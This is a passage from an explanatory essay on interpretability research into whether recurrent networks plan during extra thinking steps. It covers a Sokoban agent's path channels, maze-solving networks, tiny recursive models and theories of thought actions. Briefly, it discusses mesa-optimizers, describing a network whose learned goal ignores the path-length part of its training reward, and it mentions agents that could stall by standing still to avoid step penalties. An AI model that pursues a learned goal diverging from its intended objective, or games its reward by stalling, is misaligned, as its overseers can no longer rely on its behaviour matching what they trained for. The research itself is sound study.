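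The network's three layers have 96 channels in total, each a grid of numbers matching the board. In 20 of them, a high number at a square means the agent will push a box off that square in a particular direction. Another ten represent the player's own steps in the same way, and 29 combine several directions. Taufeeque and colleagues call these 59 the path channels. A box-right channel that is active at three squares in a row represents a plan to push a box three squares to the right.

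This level, simplified from an example in the paper, shows how the network fills these channels. The letters a and b mark empty squares.

```
#######
#@    #
# $ a #
#     #
# b . #
#######
```

The box can reach the target by going down to b and then right, or right to a and then down. Both routes take four pushes.

The network starts building a path from both the box and the target. Filters that read the board activate the box-down and box-right channels at the box and on a few squares beyond it. They also activate the box-right channel to the left of the target and the box-down channel above it, because a box pushed in those directions from there would reach the target.

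The paths then grow toward each other. One set of filters copies activation to the next square in the direction of the push, so the downward path from the box extends toward b. Another set copies activation the opposite way, so the rightward path that ends at the target extends back toward b. A third set passes activation from one direction's channel to another's, which lets a path turn a corner. These turning filters are weaker, so the network tends to keep a path straight until something stops it.

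Other filters subtract activation at walls and targets. Without these filters, the path along the bottom row would continue past the target and into the wall.

By now the box's own square is active in both the box-down channel and the box-right channel, and the agent can't push the box both ways. The network settles this by a winner-takes-all process. Each channel strengthens itself and weakens its rivals at the same square. A simplified version with made-up weights is

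new down = 1.2 × down − 0.4 × right

new right = 1.2 × right − 0.4 × down

If the value for down starts at 1.0 and the value for right at 0.9, one update changes them to 0.84 and 0.68. After four updates they are about 0.72 and 0.06. The difference grows by a factor of 1.6 with each update, so a small initial advantage soon becomes large enough to decide between the two directions.

In the level that Taufeeque and colleagues tested, both routes were visible in the network's activations early in the first step. By the end of the second step, the network had settled on the route that starts by going down. The two routes were equally long, and the network chose this one only because the channel for moving down strengthens itself slightly more than the other route's channel. When the researchers removed the connections between the two channels, both routes stayed active.

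The player still has to get into position. To push a box down, the player must move down from the square above it, so filters copy the planned downward push, shifted up by one square, into a channel for the player's downward steps. Other filters connect the player's current position to the start of the push. A last group of channels picks out the step to take now.

### Withdrawing a path that fails

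Suppose there is a wall between b and the target. The downward path reaches b, turns right and runs into the wall. Filters give the wall square a strongly negative value in the box-right channel. The filters that extend paths also spread negative values, so they carry this one back through b and up toward the box. The downward path fades, and the route through a replaces it.

Taufeeque and colleagues observed this in a 20×20 level. A path growing backward from the target went straight at a junction, turned a corner and hit a wall. The network withdrew that branch and tried the other turning, which led to the box. When the researchers made the negative value at the wall positive, the network kept the failed branch and planned to push the box through the wall.

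Taufeeque and colleagues repeated the edit in 512 levels, at moments when part of a plan had suddenly faded next to a square with a negative value. Making the value positive prevented the fading in 85.1% of cases in the long-term channels, but only 48.9% in the short-term ones. The long-term channels hold moves about 10 to 50 steps away, and the short-term channels hold the next ten or so. The network needs both because two boxes may have to cross the same square in different directions at different times. The researchers suggest that the edit works less often in the short-term channels because negative values there also help choose between directions and avoid fatal pushes.

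Four other networks, trained from different random starting weights, developed the same kinds of path channels and extension filters. Most also showed the winner-takes-all pattern. The method therefore recurs across training runs, but it may be specific to this architecture and game. Bush and colleagues found signs that a DRC network playing Mini PacMan plans only forward.

### What the gain depends on

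A pause can help only through the network's memory. To find which channels hold the useful information, Taufeeque and colleagues limited the memory of selected channels. At each step, they replaced those channels' contents with what the network would have computed from the previous observation alone, starting with a blank memory, so the channels kept one step of computation and lost everything older.

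| Channels with limited memory | Number of channels | Fall in success rate on medium levels |
|---|---|---|
| All path channels | 59 | 57.6% |
| Path channels picked at random | 37 | 41.3% |
| All other channels | 37 | 10.5% |

The middle row controls for the number of channels, since disturbing more channels should do more damage whatever they contain. Limiting the path channels did about four times as much damage as limiting an equal number of other channels. Most of the useful information the network carries between steps is therefore in the channels that hold its plan.

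A small change to this experiment would directly test whether the extra-time gain comes from planning. An experimenter could give the network six thinking steps and then, just before the first move, erase only the changes made to the path channels during the pause. If the gain comes from planning, this should eliminate it, while erasing the changes to the other channels should leave most of it intact. Until someone does this, the link between the growing plan and the extra levels solved is an inference, though a good one. The earlier finding that stronger hidden-state weights let plans reach further and solve larger levels supports it.

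The timing during training also fits. The winner-takes-all connections were absent for the first 10 million training steps and fully in place by 19 million, and most of this network's extra-time gain appeared within the first 70 million. We would expect the connections to come before most of the gain, because the network can't choose cleanly between routes without them. But many other things developed in the same period, as with the correlation that Bush and colleagues found.

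The known method explains how the network finds a route for a box, but not how it decides which box to move first. Taufeeque and colleagues list this among the things they can't account for. This is a serious gap for the extra-time question, because extra time helped disproportionately on levels where the agent tends to get the order wrong by placing a box too early.

Finding better routes may help the network choose a better order for moving the boxes. If it detects that the path for box B runs through the square where it was about to leave box A, it might move B first. But the choice of order could also come from the 21 channels that Taufeeque and colleagues could not label, which they call heuristics. Some of these channels seem to matter more on difficult levels. If the pause mainly gives the heuristics time to settle, part of the gain comes from something other than planning.

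In their earlier study, Taufeeque and colleagues trained a probe on the planned pushes of the smaller DRC(1,1) network. The probe reached an F1 score of 72.3%, predicting the next few pushes well and distant ones poorly. The network's plans also improved during thinking steps. Having a plan that could improve but didn't reach far may explain why the network gained from a pause but, unlike DRC(3,3), didn't solve levels with longer solutions.

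### Whether this is an internal model

The extension filters act as a partial internal model. They encode that pushing a box to the right moves it one square right, that walls stop the box, and that the player has to stand behind it to push. Taufeeque and colleagues call them a transition model.

Each channel represents a particular action, and editing the box-movement channels changed the agent's next action as intended in 86.3% of positions, by the same generous best-case measure as before. The copying of activation from square to square is therefore part of how the network works out what to do. The spreading pattern alone would not show this, because any filter that copies activation to a neighboring square will look like a rule for movement. Water poured into a maze also spreads one square at a time and stops at walls, without having a model of the maze.

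Even so, it is only part of a model. MuZero can use its model to predict the result of any series of moves, whereas the DRC network processes each box separately. Taufeeque and colleagues found no single representation of the whole board as it would look after several pushes. In Sokoban, moving one box often opens or closes the way for another. The network can sometimes handle such interactions, as the corridor example suggests, but the extension filters alone don't explain how.

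How the network evaluates plans is less clear. Taufeeque and colleagues argue that the strength of a path acts as its value, because strength falls when a path fails and determines which path the network chooses. But strength doesn't measure how good the outcome would be. Because of the step penalty, a path's value should fall with its length, but its strength doesn't. The network usually chooses shorter paths only because they connect the box and the target sooner.

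The researchers showed this by planting two unfinished paths in the network's memory. One would be 13 squares long when complete and the other 7, and both stopped two squares short of the target. The network chose the longer path because the activation along its straight final stretch was stronger when it reached the target. When the long path was three squares short and the short path two, the network chose the short path.

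This evidence comes from one artificial level, but a tendency to choose the first path that connects would also explain why a pause sometimes led the agent to slower solutions on ordinary levels.

The network estimates its future reward, as actor-critic training requires. In their earlier study, Taufeeque and colleagues could predict this estimate almost perfectly from activations averaged over the whole board. They suspect the network just counts the squares the agent is going to step on. If so, it makes the plan first and then computes the value from it. They looked for separate values for competing plans and found none.

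### The dispute over search

Taufeeque and colleagues have described this network in three different ways. In 2024 they wrote that the evidence "highly suggests" that it runs a search algorithm, though they could not rule out heuristics that take several steps to compute. They based this mostly on the network's behavior, specifically its pacing and the way extra time helped on hard levels. Their probes gave little support for search, because they found a plan but never several plans at once, nor anything that could choose between plans.

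In a 2025 revision, they gave more weight to the missing evidence and concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not search explicitly. Their later study of the network's weights moved back toward the search interpretation, describing the network's method as similar to a classical search from both ends. They also say in that study that the network settles the question of whether mesa-optimizers exist. Evan Hubinger and colleagues introduced the concept of a mesa-optimizer in 2019 to describe an AI that has learned to pursue goals through internal reasoning.

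New evidence explains part of the change. The later study found rival routes for a box in the activations at the same time and a process that chooses between them, neither of which the probes had detected. The low-confidence conclusion of 2025 was reasonable given the evidence at the time, but it no longer holds for the route of a single box.

The network generates partial plans and selects among them, but the selection depends on which path connects first and most strongly. Nobody has found it comparing two complete solutions to a level, such as one that moves box A first and one that moves box B first. The network can fairly be described as searching for a route for each box, but how it arrives at an overall solution remains unknown.

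The claim about mesa-optimizers conflicts less with the 2025 conclusion than it may seem to, because a system can pursue a goal by internal reasoning without listing complete plans and scoring them. The network's goal appears to be connecting boxes to targets. Unlike the training reward, this goal ignores path length. Whether this makes the network an optimizer depends on how much reasoning the word requires, which further Sokoban experiments are unlikely to settle.

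For the extra-time test, the argument over search matters less than the fact that the network builds and corrects paths over several steps. Both readings predict a gain from a pause, but they differ on how long the gain should keep growing. A search that compared complete solutions could keep finding better ones for as long as it ran, whereas a network that keeps the first workable route for each box should soon stop improving. The gain levelled off after about six thinking steps, as the second reading predicts. This is only modest evidence, because a search that ran out of memory or candidates could level off too.

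### A plan that a pause cannot improve

The ResNet that Taufeeque and colleagues trained for comparison has no memory between steps. A probe trained to read future box pushes from all its layers together reached an F1 score of 84.5%, about the same as for DRC(3,3). The probe was still right about 80% of the time for pushes 50 steps ahead. The network seems to compute a long-term plan from scratch at each step.

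The Sokoban network apparently builds its plan layer by layer. Probes that read one layer at a time became more accurate over the early and middle layers, up to an F1 score of 63.9%. Probing all layers together gave a higher score, which suggests that different layers hold different parts of the plan. Bush and colleagues also report preliminary evidence that a ResNet plans iteratively across its layers.

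Taufeeque and colleagues say that the ResNet's plan causes its actions, but they give no results from editing the plan. Their evidence is incomplete by the standard they applied to the DRC network, because an accurate probe could be decoding information that the network doesn't act on.

If the ResNet does act on the plan, the extra-time test can't detect it, because G(k) is always zero for a network without memory. The probe results show the same limit, since the decoded plan doesn't improve over an episode. The equivalent of a longer pause in this network is more layers, which an experimenter can't usefully add without further training.

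## Maze networks that improve with iteration

In the DRC network, the extra ticks probably go into building a plan. But a process can also improve with repetition without planning anything. Newton's method for the square root of 2 starts with a guess x and replaces it with the average of x and 2/x:

new x = (x + 2/x) / 2

Starting from 1, Newton's method for the square root of 2 gives 1.5, then 1.4167, then 1.4142, which is correct to four decimal places. Each step improves the answer without any planning, since there is no environment and no action whose effects the method could predict.

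Some neural networks that solve mazes are much closer to Sokoban agents than the arithmetic examples are. They apply small filters to a grid repeatedly, as a DRC network does, and solve more mazes when they run for longer. However, they take a picture of a maze and return a picture of the route instead of choosing actions. They also learn from correct answers, unlike recurrent policies trained by reward.

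### Filling dead ends

One simple way to solve a maze is dead-end filling. In each round, fill in every open square that has only one open neighbor, except the start and the goal. Stop when there is nothing left to fill. In this maze, S is the start, G is the goal, and the letters a to d mark open squares that are not on the route:

```
#######
#S a#G#
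## ## #
#d    #
#c#####
#b#####
#######
```

In the first round, a and b each have one open neighbor, so both become walls. That leaves c with one open neighbor, so it becomes a wall in the second round, and d becomes a wall in the third. Every remaining open square is on the route from S to G.

After one round, the answer would have been wrong because it would still have included c and d. The number of rounds a maze needs equals the length of its longest dead-end branch, which is three here. Suppose this branch has at most 10 squares in half of a set of mazes and at most 15 in 80% of them. Increasing the number of rounds from 10 to 15 would then raise the success rate from 50% to 80%, an extra-time gain of 30 percentage points. Larger mazes tend to have longer dead-end branches and therefore need more time, much as DRC(3,3) tended to need more time on Sokoban levels with longer solutions.

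### Connections and consequences

Does dead-end filling use an internal model? The rule depends on which squares connect, and in a maze these connections determine nearly everything about the effects of moves. A step to the right takes the walker one square to the right unless there is a wall. Filling d amounts to concluding that going there leads nowhere. The moves of an agent that then walked along the unfilled squares would depend on that conclusion.

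But the same rule would work on a map of a river system, removing the side streams and leaving the channel between two marked towns. The rule doesn't represent an agent, an action or the state that follows. A map of connections contains the information needed to build a model of movement, but it doesn't predict what happens when an agent acts.

Mazes are a poor test of whether a network has a model of what its moves do, because such a model is almost the same as a map of the maze. The two differ in Sokoban, where a box can't always move between connected squares. The DRC network's extension filters are specific to the direction of a push, so they are better evidence of a model.

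Value iteration is just as repetitive as dead-end filling, but it does use a transition model. It gives every square a value and updates all the values in each round:

new V(s) = max over a of [ r(s, a) + γ · V(s′) ]

Here s′ is the square that action a leads to from s. Suppose that stepping onto G earns a reward of 1, γ is 0.9 and all values start at 0. The first round gives the square below G a value of 1, and the second gives the next square along the route 0.9. The start is eight moves from G, so its value stays at 0 until the eighth round, when it becomes 0.9^7, or about 0.48. An agent that ran these rounds before moving and then walked toward higher values would be planning at decision time.

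Value iteration and dead-end filling both do better with more rounds, so a gain from extra rounds doesn't show which one a network uses. The number of rounds needed could distinguish them, because value iteration needs more when the goal is further from the start, while dead-end filling needs more when the dead ends are longer. Another test is to put a door on the route that opens only toward the start. Value iteration would then find the goal unreachable, but dead-end filling would still mark the route, because the squares on either side of the door remain connected.

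### From small mazes to large ones

In *Can You Learn an Algorithm?*, Schwarzschild, Borgnia and colleagues (2021) trained recurrent networks on 50,000 mazes of size 9×9 and tested them on 10,000 mazes of size 13×13. The networks repeated a block of four convolutional layers. An answer counted as correct only if it matched the true route exactly. Networks trained with 20 iterations solved about half of the larger mazes, and over 70% when run for five more iterations at test time. Extra iterations did not help on new mazes of the training size, where the networks already solved more than 97%.

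Schwarzschild and colleagues took the answer for each maze from the iteration at which the network was most confident. Longer runs gave them more candidate answers to choose from, which could account for part of the gain. This selection can't explain all of it, because later networks improved with more iterations without it.

Running for too long could also make a correct answer wrong. *End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks* (Bansal, Emam and colleagues, 2022) named this problem overthinking. Networks of the earlier type did best on 13×13 mazes at about 40 iterations and then got worse.

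Bansal and colleagues made two changes to prevent this. The first, recall, feeds the original maze back into the network at every iteration, so the network can't lose track of the problem. The second is a training method called progressive loss. It runs the network for a random number of iterations, then trains it to improve the resulting partial answer over a further random number. This discourages the network from learning steps that work only at, say, the fifth iteration. The table gives the best accuracy each type of network reached after training on 9×9 mazes:

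| Network | 13×13 mazes | 59×59 mazes |
|---|---|---|
| Feedforward | 38% | 0% |
| Recurrent | 86% | 0% |
| Recurrent, progressive loss | 86% | 0% |
| Recurrent, recall | 99.9% | 83% |
| Recurrent, recall and progressive loss | 99.9% | 97% |

Reaching 97% took nearly 1,000 iterations, although the network had trained with at most 30. With about 2,000 iterations, these networks solved 74 of 100 mazes of size 201×201 and got a single pixel wrong in another 20. These gains are far larger than any in Sokoban.

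A DRC network has recall by design, since it receives the encoded board at every tick. This may be partly why long pauses reduce its success only slightly.

Bansal and colleagues also ran a network on a maze for 50 iterations and then replaced its activations with those from a different maze. Networks without recall never recovered, but those with recall solved the maze they were being shown in at least 97% of cases.

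Dead-end filling as described above could not do this. If a square on the true route were already filled, the squares on either side would become dead ends, and the rule would erase the whole route. So the network must also be able to restore squares, perhaps by spreading a signal outward from the start and the goal.

### Reaching the same answer from any start

A method can recover from a wrong answer without replanning, as Newton's method does. When used to find the square root of 2, it converges to the same answer from any positive guess. Starting from 10 instead of 1, it gives 5.1, 2.75, 1.74, 1.444 and 1.4145.

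In *Path Independent Equilibrium Models Can Better Exploit Test-Time Computation*, Anil, Pokle and colleagues (2022) call a network path independent if its final behavior is the same regardless of its starting state. The rule "add 1 to x" is not path independent, because its result depends on both the starting value and the number of steps. Anil and colleagues propose that path-independent networks make better use of extra iterations.

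To measure how much a network's final state depends on its starting state, the researchers ran it on a maze from its usual blank state, then ran it again on the same maze from the state it had reached on a different maze. The score is the cosine similarity of the two final states, which is 1 if they point in the same direction. On 13×13 mazes, a network that scored 1.00 solved every maze, and one that scored 0.32 solved 87%. When the researchers searched for starting states that would cause wrong answers, the network that scored 1.00 still solved every maze and the other solved none.

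They then tried to change path independence directly, using a task in which the network outputs, for each position in a string of bits, whether the number of ones so far is odd. Training from random starting states raised both the path independence score and accuracy, while penalizing agreement between final states lowered both. Path independence therefore seems to contribute to the benefit of extra iterations, although training from random states could also help in other ways.

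The definition of path independence doesn't mention actions or their consequences. A network may gain from extra time because it is stable and corrects its own errors, whether or not it plans. Newton's method likewise improves with every step, though it has no model of an environment. A weather simulation does model its environment, but as Anil and colleagues point out, running it for longer doesn't improve its forecast for a given day.

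### Mazes with loops

The mazes in these experiments had exactly one route between any two squares, and the start was always at a dead end. In *On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks*, Knutson, Chyba Rabeendran and colleagues (2024) tested how the recurrent network from Bansal and colleagues and a path-independent one from Anil and colleagues perform when these conditions change.

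With 3,000 iterations, the recurrent network solved all 100 test mazes at every size up to 99×99. But its accuracy on 9×9 mazes fell from 100% to 72% when the start could have more than one open neighbor. The path-independent network's accuracy fell to 94%.

Loops reduced accuracy more. It dropped quickly as the researchers opened extra gaps in the walls, and running the recurrent network for more than 30 iterations didn't help. Dead-end filling fails in the same way. A loop offers two ways around, so none of its squares becomes a dead end, and the rule leaves the whole loop in the answer however long it runs. Value iteration would handle loops, because it compares route lengths.

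Knutson and colleagues compared the recurrent network's answers with those of dead-end filling on 143,000 mazes, with and without loops. The answers matched 98.8% of the time, including on mazes that both got wrong. These shared mistakes suggest that the network does something similar to dead-end filling. They are much stronger evidence than failure on loops alone, since a planner can also fail on problems unlike those it trained on.

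The network doesn't fully match dead-end filling, because it often can't handle a start with several open neighbors, which dead-end filling can solve. Still, the network shows that an agent's success could rise enormously with extra time even if the agent never compares where different moves would lead.

The researchers then trained new networks on mazes that included loops. Even a few loops in training raised overall accuracy a lot, but the networks became worse at extrapolating to larger mazes, and their answers no longer matched any algorithm the researchers could identify. The network with the narrowest method gained the most from extra iterations, which is another reason not to treat a larger gain as evidence of better planning.

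### Small recursive puzzle solvers

Interest in small recurrent networks grew again in 2025. In *Hierarchical Reasoning Model*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a network called HRM on about 1,000 examples per task. It has two modules, one that updates at every step and one that updates only after the first has taken several. HRM solved 74.5% of a set of 30×30 mazes whose shortest routes were longer than 110 squares, and 55% of a set of very hard Sudoku puzzles.

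The Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), which Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025) introduced in *Less is More*, replaces the two modules with a single two-layer network. It stores a current answer y and a working state z. In each round, the network updates z six times and then y once. Three such rounds make up one improvement step, and the model takes up to 16 steps. The version with an attention layer solved 85.3% of the mazes. The version that replaces attention with a simpler layer solved 87.4% of the Sudoku puzzles but none of the mazes, although it repeats its computation just as much. *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (2026) likewise notes that looping a small network is not enough unless special measures stabilize its training.

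Some of these networks improve when they run for longer than they did in training. Wang and colleagues found that HRM solved more Sudoku puzzles when they raised its limit from 8 rounds to 16 after training. *When Recursive Models Finish Computing* (2026) reports that extending a puzzle solver from 16 steps to 512 raised the number of puzzles it solved at least once from 744 to 919 out of 1,000. That count includes any puzzle whose solution the network later lost, so the gain in final answers may be smaller.

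Wang and colleagues also decoded HRM's intermediate answers on a maze. The network appeared to explore several paths at once, remove blocked or inefficient ones, and then refine what remained. Dead-end filling would also start with many open paths and remove the blocked ones, but it would not remove a path for being too long, so HRM may be doing more than that. Wang and colleagues do not identify which algorithm it uses.

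Much of the benefit of repetition may come from training. ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* examines HRM on a benchmark that requires inferring a rule from pairs of example grids. Allowing one round of refinement in training raised accuracy by 13 percentage points. A network trained with up to 16 rounds and tested with one scored over 15 points higher than a network trained and tested with one. Further rounds at test time had less effect, which suggests that repetition helped mostly by training the network to give a better first answer.

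Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues (2025), in *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1*, found something similar in a released version of TRM. The model solved 38.25% of tasks after its first recursion step and 40.5% after its fourth, and continuing to six made no difference. These figures include a vote over 1,000 altered copies of each task. Voting added 10.75 points, nearly five times as much as the later recursion steps, so this network gained more from having more attempts to select from than from computing longer on each attempt.

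It remains unclear why repetition helps more than a larger network. Jolicoeur-Martineau suspects that a small network used many times overfits less when training examples are scarce, but has no theory to support this. If that is the reason, the benefit of repetition has little to do with planning.

### How far a signal travels in one step

A pause may also help just by giving information time to spread. DRC(3,3) can carry a signal roughly nine squares per environment step, one for each layer update. A signal following a 30-square route therefore needs four steps (30/9 ≈ 3.3, rounded up). Since the network also computes during the step in which it makes its first move, three thinking steps would be enough.

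This is a rough calculation from the network's design, not an experimental result. It leaves out the pool-and-inject shortcut and the encoder, which adds a little reach. If the network works from both ends of the route, each signal needs to travel only 15 squares, which takes two steps. DRC(1,1), which updates once per step, would need 30 steps to follow the route from one end.

The calculation is the same whether the signal represents part of a planned path, a dead end that the network is filling in, or just a count of squares. In each case, the network would do better after a pause, and longer routes would need longer pauses. Both patterns appeared in DRC(3,3), but neither is strong evidence that the network was planning.

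Schwarzschild and colleagues used maze images 32 pixels wide, which a signal can cross in a straight line in 31 layers. Their networks applied 80 layers in 20 iterations, so the five extra iterations can't have helped by connecting opposite sides of the image for the first time. They could still have helped by giving signals time to follow winding corridors.

In another experiment, the researchers spaced out the points that each filter reads, which extends its reach without adding layers. For recurrent networks 36 layers deep, accuracy on the larger mazes rose from 23% to about 50%. Feedforward networks of the same depth improved only from 18% to 27%. Greater reach helped both kinds of network, but the recurrent ones were still more accurate, so how a network processes the information also matters.

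A similar test in Sokoban could keep the distance fixed by using pairs of levels with equally long routes. The order in which the agent pushes the boxes would matter in only one level of each pair. If a pause helps only by giving signals time to travel, the agent should need the same number of thinking steps on both levels.

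## Why extra steps can help a policy that has no model

Two theories from reinforcement learning deal with agents that choose actions, which the maze networks never do. Hanna and Corrado show that a pause can help an agent by switching it from one stored way of behaving to a better one. Ghugare, Bortkiewicz and colleagues prove in *On the Role of Computation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) that policies with too little computing time can't solve some tasks. Neither theory requires the agent to predict its environment.

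### Thinking as an action

Hanna and Corrado add three things to the standard Markov decision process: a set of thought states, a set of thought actions, and a rule for how thought actions change the thought state. They call the result a thought Markov decision process. At each step, the agent looks at the environment state s and its thought state τ and picks either an environment action or a thought action. An environment action can change s and earn reward, but leaves τ as it was. A thought action changes τ, leaves s as it was and earns nothing. The value function covers both kinds of state:

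v_π(s, τ) = E[ Σ γ^t · r(s_t, a_t) | s_0 = s, τ_0 = τ ]

A thought action takes up a time step, so it discounts every later reward by an extra factor of γ. Hanna and Corrado assume that rewards are never negative and that the agent can always reach a positive one.

While τ stays fixed, the policy is a complete rule for acting in the environment. An agent with two thought states therefore stores two policies, and a thought action can switch it between them.

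A DRC network's memory resembles a thought state because it changes during a pause while the board stays the same. But it also changes whenever the agent moves. Hanna and Corrado mention a version of their theory in which the agent thinks and acts at the same time, which would fit the network better, but they do not analyze it.

### Why an optimal policy never thinks

Let V(s) be the highest value the agent could get from s using only environment actions. Thought actions earn nothing and don't change s, so no policy can do better than V(s) in any thought state. A policy that ignores τ and always takes the best environment action achieves V(s) in every thought state. If it takes k thought actions first, it gets at most γ^k · V(s), which is less than V(s) because γ is below 1 and V(s) is positive. An optimal policy therefore never takes thought actions.

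The proof assumes that the agent can have the best action for every state ready to use, however hard that action is to work out. An agent still in training doesn't have all of these actions ready, so thinking can be worthwhile for it.

Hanna and Corrado study this with policy iteration, a method that alternates between two operations. It computes the value of the current policy in every state, then changes the policy to take whichever action looks best according to those values. For an environment action a and a thought action c that leads to τ′, the values it compares are

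q(s, τ, a) = r(s, a) + γ · E[ v_π(s′, τ) ]

q(s, τ, c) = γ · v_π(s, τ′)

Suppose the current policy acts in (s, τ), and the improvement step replaces that action with c. Then γ · v_π(s, τ′) must be larger than the value of every environment action, including the one the policy used to take, which is worth v_π(s, τ). It follows that

v_π(s, τ′) > v_π(s, τ) / γ ≥ v_π(s, τ)

Policy iteration selects a thought only if it leads to a thought state from which the current policy is worth more (their Theorem 5). With γ = 0.9, the policy has to be worth at least 11% more from there to make up for the step spent thinking.

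### A corridor with two stored policies

Their example is a corridor of ten squares with the goal at the right end. The stored policy always moves left in thought state τ₀ and always moves right in τ₁. The discount factor is 0.9. Assume reaching the goal earns a reward of 1, and number the squares from 1 to 10.

An agent in square 6 needs four moves to reach the goal. In τ₁ its value is 0.9³ = 0.729, because the reward comes with the fourth move. In τ₀ its value is 0, because it walks left forever. The first improvement step compares the choices open to an agent in τ₀:

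| Choice in τ₀ | Value in square 6 | Value in square 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Move left | 0 | 0 |
| Move right | 0 | 1 |
| Think, switching to τ₁ | 0.9 × 0.729 = 0.656 | 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 |

Moving right from square 6 is worth nothing at this point because in square 7 the agent would still be in τ₀ and would turn back. Thinking is worth 0.656, so the agent learns to think first and then walk to the goal. In square 9, moving right is better than thinking because the agent reaches the goal at once.

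With each further round, the agent learns to walk right from one more square without thinking first, working backward from the goal. After four rounds, it can do this from square 6, where acting directly is now worth 0.729 instead of 0.656. After ten rounds, the agent no longer thinks on any square.

In the corridor, if an experimenter forces the initial agent to take one thinking step that switches it from τ₀ to τ₁, its success rate rises from 0 to 100%. This is the largest gain possible on the extra-time test, yet the agent has no model and only looks up an action for its square and thought state. Exact policy iteration uses the environment's transition probabilities to compute values, but only during training, and model-free methods estimate those values from experience instead.

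After one round of training, forcing an extra step would gain nothing, because the agent would already think when it needed to. Pacing in Sokoban similarly hides part of the benefit of extra time.

### When to stop thinking

An agent may need several thoughts to reach a good stored policy. Hanna and Corrado show that if policy iteration selects two thoughts in a row, each leads to a policy with a higher value than the one before. The agent stops thinking when one more thought would improve the policy too little to offset the discounting of delayed reward.

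Suppose three thought states in sequence have policies worth 0.50, 0.60 and 0.65, and γ is 0.9. The first thought is worthwhile because 0.9 × 0.60 = 0.54, which is more than 0.50. The second is not, because 0.9 × 0.65 = 0.585, which is less than 0.60. If an experimenter forced the second thought, the agent's policy would still improve slightly.

So switching between stored policies can also produce a gain that grows over several steps and then levels off. The plateau after about six thinking steps in Sokoban is compatible with both this switching and a network that finishes its plan.

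The theory could also explain why the DRC network's gain from extra thinking time on medium Sokoban levels declined slowly during training. In the corridor, thinking becomes less valuable as the policy in the starting thought state improves. But the decline in Sokoban has several other possible explanations, including faster planning, so it is only weak evidence for the theory.

### Step penalties in Sokoban

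Sokoban breaks the theory's assumption that rewards are never negative, because the agent loses points at every step. Hanna and Corrado excluded negative rewards because an agent that loses points by acting but not by thinking might think forever to put off the loss.

In the usual version of Sokoban, however, delay isn't free, because pacing carries the same step penalty as any other move. If a thought costs c points, policy iteration selects it only if γ · v(s, τ′) − c is greater than v(s, τ), which means

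v(s, τ′) > ( v(s, τ) + c ) / γ

With the penalty and discount that Taufeeque and colleagues used (c = 0.1 and γ = 0.97), a policy with a value of 2 would have to be replaced by one with a value above about 2.16. The new policy also has to be better when values are negative, as long as v(s, τ) is not below −c / (1 − γ), or about −3.3, which is the value of receiving the step penalty forever and no other reward. Only the penalty for pushing boxes off targets could make the value lower.

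The main conclusion therefore holds in Sokoban, where an agent should delay only if it expects to play better afterward. It would not hold if waiting carried a much smaller penalty than moving. In the networks that Taufeeque and colleagues retrained with a small penalty for no-ops, an agent in a level it could no longer win could save points by standing still, even if its memory never changed. The assumption is meant to exclude this kind of stalling.

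### Adding numbers and visiting corners

Part of Hanna and Corrado's theory is that training should favor thinking only if thoughts already improve the model's answers. They tested whether thoughts did this in 11 open language models before any further training. Each model had to add five four-digit numbers. In one condition, the prompt ended with the sum to compute. In the other, the researchers also wrote out the intermediate steps, replacing the first numbers with their running total.

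Every model did better with the steps. Tulu-2-7b improved the least, from 0.3% to 28.5%, and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct improved the most, from 0.9% to 95.2%.

But the researchers supplied the steps, and all of them were correct. One prompt ended with "20018 + 6850 =", so the model had only one addition left to do. This shows that a helpful thought state exists, as Theorem 5 requires, but not that the models would reach it by themselves. The improvement also isn't comparable to a gain from a pause, which gives the agent time but no information. Adding the same amount of irrelevant text would have shown how much of the improvement came from the content of the steps.

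In Hanna and Corrado's other experiment, the agent produced its own thoughts. It could move in four directions on a 5×5 grid or output the letter A, B or C, which had no effect on the grid. They first trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to imitate a player that repeatedly chose a letter at random and then walked to the matching corner (lower right for A, upper left for B). The network learned to associate each letter with a walk to its corner.

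They then used reinforcement learning to teach the agent a new task, visiting the lower right corner and then the upper left. The agent earned a reward only after it had visited both corners in that order. They compared four agents, with and without the earlier training and with and without the letters.

The agent with both earlier training and letters learned by far the fastest. After training, it output A, walked to the lower right, then output B and walked to the upper left. The two agents without earlier training never learned the task. The agent with earlier training but no letters learned it, but much more slowly. It had learned to use a few moves in place of a letter, since after two or three steps down it tended to continue to the lower right corner.

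This is the same effect as in the corridor, but in a trained network. The letter A improved the agent's behavior by triggering a walk it had already learned, and nobody trained the network to predict where a move would take the agent. Hanna and Corrado did not examine the network's activations, so it may have learned to make such predictions anyway, but the task did little to encourage this.

### Policies with a time limit

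Ghugare and colleagues drop the assumption that the best action is always ready to use. They treat a policy as a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. It reads a description of the state and runs step by step until it outputs one of two actions. A policy is t-bounded if it takes at most t(n) steps for any state description of length n. Each policy's program must also be shorter than some fixed length, so it can't store an unlimited table of answers.

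Their Policy Hierarchy Theorem concerns two time limits, g and t, where g grows clearly more slowly than t (for example, g = n² and t = n³). It shows that there is a task whose optimal policy runs within a constant multiple of t, while every policy limited to time g performs arbitrarily worse.

The proof constructs a task in which each state describes a computer program. A slow policy can simulate the program on that state for a limited time and output the opposite of the program's answer. The task counts this output as correct and deducts R points for a wrong answer. Any fast policy is a program, so one of the states describes it. In that state, the correct answer is the opposite of the one the fast policy gives.

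Such states can be extremely rare. If programs could be up to 100 bits long, the agent would encounter its own description about once in 10³⁰ episodes. The fast policy does much worse only because R can be arbitrarily large. The theorem therefore proves that time can matter, but not how much it matters in ordinary tasks.

Every episode of this task lasts one step, with no later states to predict and no future actions to compare, so planning ahead can't explain why the extra time helps. The slow policy does run a simulation, but it simulates a program rather than its environment.

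A second theorem concerns tasks that take longer than those in training. Each correct answer shortens the state description by one symbol, a wrong answer ends the episode, and the agent earns a reward only if it reaches the end. A fast policy can match the optimal one on the short training tasks by memorizing the answers, since there are finitely many such tasks, but it fails on infinitely many longer ones. The agent's actions in this task affect later steps, but the correct answer at each step still depends only on the current state description, so the agent again has no need to look ahead.

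Rusch and colleagues use the same framework to show that varying the computing time from state to state can take much less computation than using a fixed amount. Their proof also uses one-step tasks, where a few hard states force a fixed-time policy to compute for longer in every state.

### Recurrent policies on 31 tasks

To see whether extra computation helps in practice, Ghugare and colleagues built a small recurrent network around what they call an interpolation recurrent unit (IRU). It starts with a blank cell c and updates it N times before each action:

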